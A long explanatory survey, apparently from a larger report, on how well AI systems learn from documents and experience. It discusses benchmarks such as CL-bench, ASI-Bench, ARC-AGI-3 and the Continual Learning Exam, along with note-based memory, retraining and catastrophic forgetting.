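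In Active Reading, a method developed by Lin and colleagues, a model generates its own strategies for studying each document and then trains on the results. Their 8-billion-parameter models scored 66% on factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary training on the same documents. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, they scored 26%, about two and a half times the score from ordinary training. The Wikipedia questions call for single facts, while many FinanceBench questions require combining several figures. This suggests that training is better at teaching a model facts than at preparing it to work with them. A score of 26% is also too low to rely on for work in which the model could be given the report as input.

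Whether it is worth training a model on documents also depends on how often the model will use them. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, by a common rule of thumb. At 350 synthetic tokens for each original one, training on the library in Yang and colleagues' experiment would take as much computation as the same model reading all of it about 1,050 times, not counting the computation GPT-4 used to generate the synthetic text. A busy firm might consult its manuals more often than that, but a harness can fetch only the few pages relevant to a question, which takes far less computation than reading the whole library.

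Researchers are looking for methods that use fewer resources. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a compact representation of a document that a model can load in place of the full text, while *SIEVE* (2026) aims to train a text's content into a model's weights using few examples. Both use Kalamang as a test. Their materials combine grammar with long word lists, and SIEVE's also include example sentences, so a good score would not by itself show that a model had learned the grammar rules.

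### New rules and procedures

A model can answer questions about a document and still be unable to apply it to a case that the document doesn't discuss. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply new material in this way. Experts prepared 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the entire legal system of an invented country. The rest is either altered real content or real content too new or obscure for models to have learned much of it. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was almost no help.

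With the material in their input, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. These figures look worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion on its list, and the lists average 16.6 criteria. Suppose a model meets each criterion independently with probability $p$. Then

$$p^{16.6} = 0.237, \qquad p \approx 0.92.$$

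Real criteria aren't independent, and some lists are much longer than others, so 92% is only a rough guide. Still, a model could fail three-quarters of the tasks while getting most of each answer right. That might be good enough for a first draft of a memo, but often it wouldn't be for a safety procedure.

One task involves software for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function because it wasn't in the documentation. But its alternative left out a documented, legally required airspace request and didn't specify which drone should fly or where. The response met two of the four criteria. Asking only whether the function exists would not have revealed these omissions.

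Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and a failure could have more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55% of its failures and misused something in 62%. For Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, the figures were 66% and 63%. When stronger models fail, they are therefore less likely to have overlooked something, but about as likely to have misapplied what they read. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 18.1%, so progress in other areas doesn't guarantee progress here.

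The models' success depended heavily on the kind of material. On regulations that resemble a reference manual, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Legal advice was harder, because the model had to weigh evidence and decide which principles applied. Tasks based on experimental data or simulated environments were harder still, because the model often had to work out the underlying rule itself, and models solved about 11% of them.

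This can be reconciled with the Kalamang results, where models relied on examples and got little from stated rules, because the tasks differ. A model can translate a sentence without using a general rule, by finding similar sentences and substituting words. It can't get the path of an electron in a new magnetic field by copying from the nearest measurement. Models seem to be good at using examples that closely resemble the new case and fairly good at looking up an explicit rule. They do worse when they have to infer a rule or choose among several that might apply.

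The models mostly had the information that the graders expected them to use, so gaps in the material are unlikely to explain the low scores. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 requirements from the benchmark and could trace 95.5% of them to the task or its material. Nearly three-quarters were stated explicitly, and only 0.4% were impossible to derive. The paper also tested twelve existing methods for getting more out of the material, and they gained little over putting all of it in the input.

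Models do even worse with untidy records. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test, uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs. One task is to work out from a long chat when and where a book club agreed to have dinner. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks. Models often confused who had said what. The solving rate wasn't strongly related to input length, whereas in the original CL-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

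On the evidence so far, scores have risen slowly. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* gives a later result for GPT-5.5 of 22.2% on CL-bench Life. *CLBench-V*, a version with images as well as text, reports a best overall score of 0.28 among six models. One model was best at picking up new knowledge and a different one at applying it, which is further evidence that these are separate abilities. More capable models have since come out, so the results are a better guide to what makes such tasks difficult than to how well the newest systems would do.

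A test much like CL-bench could show whether a model has reached the milestone of handling new cases under a newly published manual. The accountants compared with the model would have to be graded by the same all-or-nothing criteria, since they would surely fail some tasks too.

### From one answer to a long task

About half of the tasks in CL-bench come in series, but the later ones build on standard solutions to the earlier ones, so a model's mistake in one task doesn't affect the next. In a firm's bookkeeping, by contrast, a lease entered under the wrong heading in January distorts every later report until somebody notices, and the rule that would have prevented the mistake may not come up again for weeks.

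Small error rates matter much more under these conditions. If its errors were independent, a model that follows a manual correctly 98% of the time would complete 50 dependent steps without an error only about 36% of the time. But a long task often gives the model a chance to correct itself. If the drone software had rejected the incomplete flight plan with an error message, Gemini 3 Pro might have gone back to the documentation and found the missing request. Results for single answers could therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do on longer work.

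Benchmarks of long tasks don't measure how much AI systems learn from documents. A system might complete a task entirely with knowledge from pretraining, or fail because it clicked on the wrong button. Systems have still achieved substantial results on these benchmarks. In September 2026, leaderboards from Snorkel AI, a data company, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on Agents' Last Exam, a set of extended professional tasks, with a pass rate of 38.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long workflows on a computer, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3%.

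An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same system a long task in unfamiliar software, once with the manual and once without, as Dou and colleagues did for single answers. In a third version, a person could point out the relevant rule at each step. If this helped a lot, the system's main weakness would be finding the right passage at the right time. If it helped little, the weakness would be in applying the rule or carrying out the work.

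## What written material does not supply

An accountant who followed every page of her firm's manual would still do the job badly for a while, because manuals leave things out. An experienced colleague knows some things he can't put into words, and others he can explain but she could do only after practice. He also knows facts that are easy to state but that nobody has written down, such as which supplier sends every invoice twice. Each of these gaps is a reason to doubt that learning from books is enough, and each needs a different remedy.

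### Tacit knowledge, practice and local facts

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that we know more than we can tell. People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but can't explain how.

The economist David Autor applied this idea to computers in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers had to spell out each step for the machine, so computers took over work that follows explicit rules, while work that calls for judgement, common sense or dexterity stayed with people. Autor saw two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as they do for factory robots, or they can have the machine infer the rules from examples. Language models learn from examples, so the paradox limits them much less than it limits a hand-written system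 like Cyc. But a model trained on text can learn tacit knowledge only if that knowledge affected what people wrote.

Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) is about skill that comes from activity. Arrow argued that people learn by trying to solve problems, so an industry's productivity depends partly on how much it has already produced. One of his examples was aircraft manufacture, where the labour needed to build the $N$th airframe of a given type fell roughly as

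$$L(N) = L(1)\,N^{-1/3}.$$

Each doubling of the number built therefore cut the labour per airframe by about 21%, and reducing it to a tenth would take a thousand times as many airframes. At a Swedish ironworks, output per hour of work rose nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. These figures show how productivity rose with experience, but not how much of the gain came from knowledge that someone could have written down for the next factory.

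Skill and practice gained elsewhere don't supply local facts. The new accountant can't deduce which supplier sends invoices twice, so she learns it by asking someone or by paying a bill twice. She can then pass the fact on in one sentence, so the hard part is discovering it and realizing that it is worth recording.

### Teaching the saxophone with notes

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems need to learn on the job. He gave the example of a child learning the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. He then imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker's music without any practice. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. In his view, users who refine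 a model's written instructions are teaching by the same method.

The example is persuasive because every pupil is a beginner making a first attempt, and the skill depends on the lips and fingers, so the notes have to take the place of practice. It shows that notes can't replace practice at a physical skill, but not that they are useless to someone who has already practised. An experienced clarinettist would get much more out of them than a beginner. A language model is in some ways more like the experienced clarinettist, because it has had a lot of training on related work before it sees any notes.

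Whether the example applies to a given job depends on how much of the benefit of practice survives being put into words. Let $S_0$ be a newcomer's score without help, $S_p$ the score after practice, and $S_n$ the score of a different newcomer who has only read the practised person's notes. The share that the notes carry is then

$$f = \frac{S_n - S_0}{S_p - S_0}.$$

For the saxophone $f$ is close to 0, and for the combination of a safe it is 1. Most office work presumably falls in between. Patel's experience suggests that a model can pick up some of what an editor wants. When he drafted essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it made good suggestions after he rewrote one and showed it the result. It lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. He doubted that a written summary could preserve it, and said that a coding assistant would sometimes undo a hard-won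 improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

### Research projects without the procedure

Patel's example takes away practice and leaves the notes. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, taking away written help to see how much AI agents could still do. It set 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each at four levels of help with the same goal, data and scoring. In one project, the most detailed version gave the agent the equation that governs a physical system and the steps for solving it numerically, while the least detailed gave only measurements and the result to predict. The averages below cover 18 pairings of a model with a harness.

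| What the agent received | Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" reasoning setting | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, data and full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Goal, data and the method to use | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

The agents scored about 22 points lower on average without the detailed procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower without the name of the method as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure rather than choosing one. The agents also processed 59% more tokens when they had only the method than when they had the full procedure, which fits this conclusion. They used fewer tokens when they could choose a method themselves, so being told the method without the steps may even have held them back.

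Experts wrote out the missing steps for the fullest version of each project, so the steps can't be tacit knowledge in the strict sense, although Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, connected the result with Polanyi. They are more like things that practising scientists know but papers tend to skip. The models' pretraining data presumably included a great deal about these methods, yet the models could not reliably reconstruct the steps. That is evidence that reading is not enough, at least for these models, but it also shows how much they gain when someone fills in what is missing.

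More computation did little to close the gap. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from "xhigh" to "ultra" added 10.7 points when it had only the goal and data, and 9.0 when it had the full procedure. Claude Opus 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol with the procedure and fell 11 points behind without any guidance, though its scores come from a single run. The ability to follow a procedure therefore seems partly separate from the ability to devise one.

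Some of the drop might come from the scoring. An agent could lose points for making a defensible choice that differs from the one behind the reference result, although reviewers checked the tasks and scoring code for such faults. Scientists would also do worse without a procedure, and only testing them at the same four levels would show whether the agents depend unusually heavily on written help.

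### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from language models helps people with work they have to do by hand, unlike the work in *ASI-Bench*, which is done on a computer. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both worked for eight weeks without a teacher. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

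So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

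Other measures favoured the models slightly. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

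A lack of tacit knowledge probably explains only part of the low completion rates. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach manual technique better than reading about it. But novices did much better than expected on one task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. On another, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, which is ordinary factual knowledge. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful, perhaps because they didn't know enough to ask good questions or spot bad answers.

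The trial used models from mid-2025 and gave participants only four hours of training in using them, so it is weak evidence about what current models could do for a novice, and even weaker evidence about what they could do for an expert. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast fits the idea that written help is more useful when the work is done on a computer. However, the two studies used different tasks and measures, and in the computer-based study the benefit disappeared on a test that asked for long answers.

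### Games without instructions

A system can find out how something works by trying things, even if nobody has written it down. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests this directly. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and nobody tells it the rules or even the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so little of what a model has read about the world applies to them. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

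The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with the number taken by people new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level about as efficiently as they do, so a low score can mean that it solved some levels but used more actions than necessary. The foundation's paper reports that leading AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September.

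Astra also scored 99.9% on a second harness, and comparing the two tests how much information notes can preserve. On the standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down as it plays. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to rely on notes alone. A system on the standard harness is a little like Patel's pupils because it must rely on notes about what happened earlier, although it wrote them itself.

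OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. As the record grew, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

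The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that using the same one for every provider keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but readers have to distinguish between the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

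Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that the notes failed because the model often didn't write down things it could have. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. If the missing knowledge were impossible to put into words, more effort shouldn't have recovered so much of it. But extra reasoning also lets a model work out again what its notes left out, so the higher scores may not come entirely from better notes.

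Other results also suggest that models can do well in these games by using explicit descriptions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. ARC Prize has not verified that figure, and the method reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result, which raises the score.

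With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. A system can therefore learn how an unfamiliar environment works without a manual, and with less trial and error than a person. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a wrong move does little harm. An accountant can't learn by posting a few hundred incorrect entries, and only other people know some of what she needs, so experimenting with the ledger wouldn't reveal it.

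### Practice in simulation and traces in records

People who expect AI to overcome these gaps usually accept that reading alone is not enough, but they argue that developers can supply the rest cheaply. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on simulated tasks, and much tacit knowledge leaves traces in recordings, drafts, corrections and decisions.

The argument about practice is strongest where a computer can check the result. In its paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate work in any field they know enough about, provided it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. In such a field, a model can repeatedly generate new problems, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. This matters given Arrow's curve, because a model can get a thousand times as much experience by running many copies of a simulation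 at once, while most workers cannot get that much. The foundation suspects that models practised this way on its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained the numbering. Similar practice might account for part of the recent progress on ARC-AGI-3.

Patel doubted that a model could set up such practice for itself from an employer's general feedback. His editors improved by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste, and nobody had to build a training exercise for each one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people probably learn on the job in much the same way as reinforcement learning works, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn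 less from each attempt, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also guessed that ordinary further training with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve the editing problems Patel described.

The disagreement is largely about whether a model can tell good work from bad when no exact check exists. If its judgement is slightly off, practice will make it better at satisfying that judgement and possibly worse at the job. A model that practises editing against its own idea of a good clip could do thousands of rounds and still not learn what Patel's audience likes. Greenblatt's condition, that the judgement must stay accurate while the model optimizes against it, is demanding. Success at programming and puzzle games is weak evidence that models can meet it in work where quality is a matter of taste or takes months to show.

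Language is the best example of tacit knowledge in records. Most people can't state the rules of their own grammar, but their sentences follow those rules, and models learned them from the sentences. Patel's rewritten paragraph similarly showed the model preferences that he might have struggled to describe. An editor's cuts or an accountant's corrections may do the same if a firm keeps both the old and new versions. Records are less useful when they include a decision but not what prompted it. A ledger might show that someone moved a payment to another account, but not that she did so after a phone call with the client.

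Physical skill used to look like the hardest case for this reply, but there are now some signs of progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic says the model can control robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But sorting parts is a narrow job, and a factory can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot, which is the first of Autor's two ways around Polanyi's paradox. A simulated arm avoids many difficulties a real one faces, such as worn grippers and slippery objects. Neither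 result shows that a robot could learn a varied manual job as a new employee does.

The reply is weakest for local facts. A simulated firm contains only what its builders put into it, so practising there could teach a model to check for duplicate invoices but not which supplier sends them. Company records might identify the supplier, if someone has noted it or if the pattern shows up in past payments. Otherwise the model has to ask a colleague or notice the second invoice when it arrives, and then remember the supplier next time.

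## How systems keep what they learn at work

Imagine that an AI system keeps a firm's books and files the monthly fee for a design tool under IT. A partner moves the fee to marketing and explains that the firm charges each tool to the team that uses it. Whether the system gets next month's fee right depends on what becomes of that correction after the session ends. With a subscript $n$ to count the updates, the update rule from *Continual Learning Exam* is

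$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $s$ for the persistent state. The experience, $e_n$, here includes the original entry, the partner's change, her explanation, and any older records the system reuses. The update procedure, $U_n$, might include an instruction to write notes after each session and a training run that engineers start every few months. It has a subscript because the procedure can also change, for example if the system learns to take better notes.

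Suppose the weights stay fixed, and at the end of the session the model records in $s$ that the firm charges tools to the teams that use them. Next month the harness has to find that note and put it into the input, and the model has to apply it to the new invoice. If writing, finding and applying the note each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the correction works only about 73% of the time.

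Developers can instead train the model on the correction, as an example in which "marketing" is a better answer than "IT". Training on this and many other examples changes $\theta$, and the new model may then file the fee correctly without any note.

### Notes, skill files and records

Most products that carry lessons between sessions store them in notes. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in late 2026 as "entirely explicit", meaning it happens through text files that a harness feeds to the model. *Continual Learning Exam* gives two work assistants as examples, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Both follow preset procedures for memory and skills, but the model has some choice about what to keep.

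A typical harness loads a few short notes into every session and leaves longer documents on disk for the model to search. Skill files describe whole procedures, such as closing the month's accounts. Writing a lesson down is the fastest way to retain it, because the note can take effect in the next session. A person can also read, correct or delete the note. Writing a note takes almost no computation, but the model has to process it again every time the harness loads it.

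Notes also take up space. If each session has room for 300,000 tokens of notes and the system adds 5,000 a day, the space runs out in 60 days. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that the memory either grows without limit or is compressed, which may discard something critical. They add that models perform worse as their inputs get longer, and that a model with fixed weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work.

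The reason for a decision is especially easy to lose. A note that reads "Charge the design tool to marketing" is shorter than one with the partner's explanation and gives the same answer next month. But the shorter note doesn't help the system decide where to charge the next tool the firm buys, and it becomes wrong if the sales team takes over the design tool. A test that repeated the original case would not distinguish between the two notes. Patel's coding assistant failed in much the same way when it undid improvements after its summary left out the reason for them.

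Models also use notes when they aren't relevant. Pathways AI gives the example of Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question relates to the user's job search. Good notes are hard to write because the model has to judge what information a new session will lack. Developers could train this skill directly. In one untested proposal, a model would finish a task and write notes, and developers would score the notes by how well new sessions use them on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

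### Retraining on data from the job

In a press release, Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for retraining models, describes the usual steps. The software records what the model was asked, what it did and how users responded, then turns useful cases, such as repeated failures, into training examples. A user's edit to a suggested reply shows which version was better, and a customer who reopens a support ticket shows that the answer failed. After training, the developers test the new model on current requests and release it in stages. The press release explains how the process is meant to work but is weaker evidence of how well it works.

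Several companies now sell this service. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers connect an openly available model to their work software, and the platform retrains the model on the results. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. The other named clients are Decagon, Mercor and Nvidia, which is also an investor. Competitors include Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute. Continual learning is therefore no longer "entirely" a matter of text files, at least in specialized products. The list of clients shows that firms want retraining, but it doesn't show how well the retrained models learn.

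Retraining is slow because the partner's correction has no effect until a training run has finished and the new model has passed its tests. Even then, one example may change very little. The firm pays for training and testing, and running separate weights for each customer costs a provider more than running one shared model. When a better base model comes out, the firm has to train again, although it can reuse its examples.

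The new training may also damage old abilities. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's error on earlier tasks and $L_{\text{new}}$ its error on the new data. One training step changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the direction in which the new error rises fastest. The effect on the old tasks is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

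If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old error falls too, but if they point in opposite directions, the old error rises. A procedure that measures only $L_{\text{new}}$ does not detect this rise, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says researchers first saw such forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago and claims it is just as inevitable in modern language models. The findings reviewed in *Continual Learning in Transition* are more mixed. In one study, repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) weakened knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more. In another, training on a series of new tasks also eroded models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

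But a third study found that some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable. The models still had the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the task, and freezing their lowest layers largely prevented this. Replay, which mixes a little of the original data into the new data, helped models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn from large new collections of text with almost no loss. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from other sources, because the model learns from its own outputs and stays closer to its earlier behaviour.

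Developers can limit forgetting when they have suitable old data and time to test. A firm that adapts someone else's model may not have the original data. It can still use methods that don't need it, such as elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

### Changing part of the model during use

Test-time training avoids the wait for a new version. The system builds a small training exercise from whatever it is currently reading, such as predicting the next part of the text, and uses the errors to adjust some of its parameters. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters that can change and $x$ for the current input, each adjustment is

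$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\phi; x),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the exercise. The partner's correction could start to change the model within seconds. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful adjustments for later interactions. A system that resets $\phi$ after each session is back where it started.

In Google's Nested Learning, parts of a model learn at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains that fast-changing parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. In principle, the exchange with the partner would affect the fast parts at once, and the slower parts would change if similar corrections kept coming. Google built a prototype called Hope and reported that it predicted text better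 than a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. Hope also found specific facts in long inputs better than several alternatives did. Neither result shows that Hope could get better at a job over several months.

Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, said that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it. Dorovatas and colleagues also warn that designs that keep updating parts of the main model are still prone to forgetting, and that storing the changes in a separate neural memory only moves the problem to that memory.

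These designs need extra computation during use and, if they learn separately for each customer, storage for what each copy has learned. They are also harder to test, because a model may change after it passes a safety test. Goodhart said that fixed weights help people trust a system: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Hope remains a research prototype, while the commercial products described above rely on notes or scheduled retraining.

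Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining quick notes with slower changes to the weights. Their system would store new experience in a long-term memory that it could use immediately. Occasionally, between tasks, it would replay that memory and train the main model on whatever seemed generally useful. For example, the firm's rule about software might stay in a note, while a better way of checking invoices might go into the weights. They present this as a research plan and say that building such systems at scale is largely an open problem.

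### Wrong lessons that last

Suppose the partner moved the design fee to marketing only because the IT budget had run out in December. If the system records her change as a general rule, it will misfile later fees. The books will look consistent, and the system may treat its own past entries as evidence for the rule. Learning Reader's builders worried about a similar loop, in which a system's misreadings would affect how it interpreted later texts.

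A system can also draw the wrong lesson from a success. If it changes three things in a rejected report and the next version passes, it may record all three as necessary when only one was.

An error in a note is fairly easy to fix once someone notices it, because a person can delete the line. An error in the weights is harder to fix because there is no line to delete. Developers can go back to an earlier version of the model, but that also discards every good lesson it has learned since. They can also train the model on examples that contradict the error, but that risks more forgetting.

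### What the Continual Learning Exam found

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, tests how well AI agents handle connected assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" covering 89 roles, from finance to healthcare. Each ladder has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one ladder, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent has to work out which later bug fixes matter, investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old version and check its security. It then writes a notice for customers who already bought the chips. Each later assignment uses the results of earlier ones.

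The researchers tested 17 configurations, each pairing one of 11 models with one of four harnesses. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the exam did not measure learning through retraining or test-time training. Each agent worked through the ladders in the same order and could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. To pass a level, an agent had to meet every item on a checklist, which averaged 27 items. Levels that an agent never reached counted as failures.

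Every configuration took the exam twice. In one run, it could submit its work for each level only once. In the other, it was told which general category of requirement it had failed and could revise the work once. The table shows nine of the 17 configurations.

| Harness | Model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and revision | Ladders finished, with feedback and revision | Cost of run with feedback |
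|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% | $721 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% | $506 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% | $211 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | 12.5% | $83 |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% | $395 |
| Hermes-Agent | Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% | $135 |
| Hermes-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% | $97 |
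| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% | $212 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% | $48 |

Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.67% of the levels and finishing 28 of the 120 ladders. Feedback with one revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and 16 of the 17 configurations improved. The gains didn't always extend to the later levels. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, passed more of the early levels after feedback but finished no more ladders.

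The Hermes-Agent harness beat OpenClaw with all six models that the researchers ran on both, by an average of 11.4 points in the run with feedback. But it also used nearly twice as many tokens, and a harness does much more than store notes, so better memory may not explain the gap. Newer models didn't always do better. On Hermes-Agent with feedback, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of the levels, three points less than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

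The grading may have made the scores too low. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but it rejects a good submission if it wrongly fails even one item. If its mistakes were independent, it would misjudge at least one item on more than half of all 27-item checklists. The mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous items, so the effect is likely to be smaller.

### Does the exam measure learning?

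An agent could get similar scores without learning anything. Suppose it passes every level it reaches with the same probability $p$, regardless of what it did before. Then it finishes $p^5$ of the ladders, and the share of all levels that it passes is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}.$$

A system with a constant chance $p = 0.75$ of passing each level it reaches would finish 23.7% of the ladders and pass 45.8% of the levels, which is very close to Claude Opus 5's result. Opus 5's pass rate wasn't constant, though. With feedback, it passed 86% of the first levels but only 66% of the second levels it reached. Still, we can't tell from its overall scores how much of its success came from learning and how much from already being good at the tasks.

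Pass rates rose later in the ladders. In the run with feedback, the median configuration passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. The agents may have learned from the earlier assignments, but they also reached the fifth level only on ladders that suited them. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges both explanations. Agents could also reopen files from earlier levels of the same ladder, so they may have passed some later levels by reusing old work rather than by learning to do it better.

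The gain from feedback has a similar problem, because the agents got a second attempt as well as information. Some would have passed the second time without the information. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests isolating what agents carry over between ladders with a further run that resets the harness to its initial knowledge before each ladder and keeps everything else the same. Resetting it before every level instead, but leaving the work files in place, would also measure learning within a ladder.

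*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) expresses the comparison as

$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t),$$

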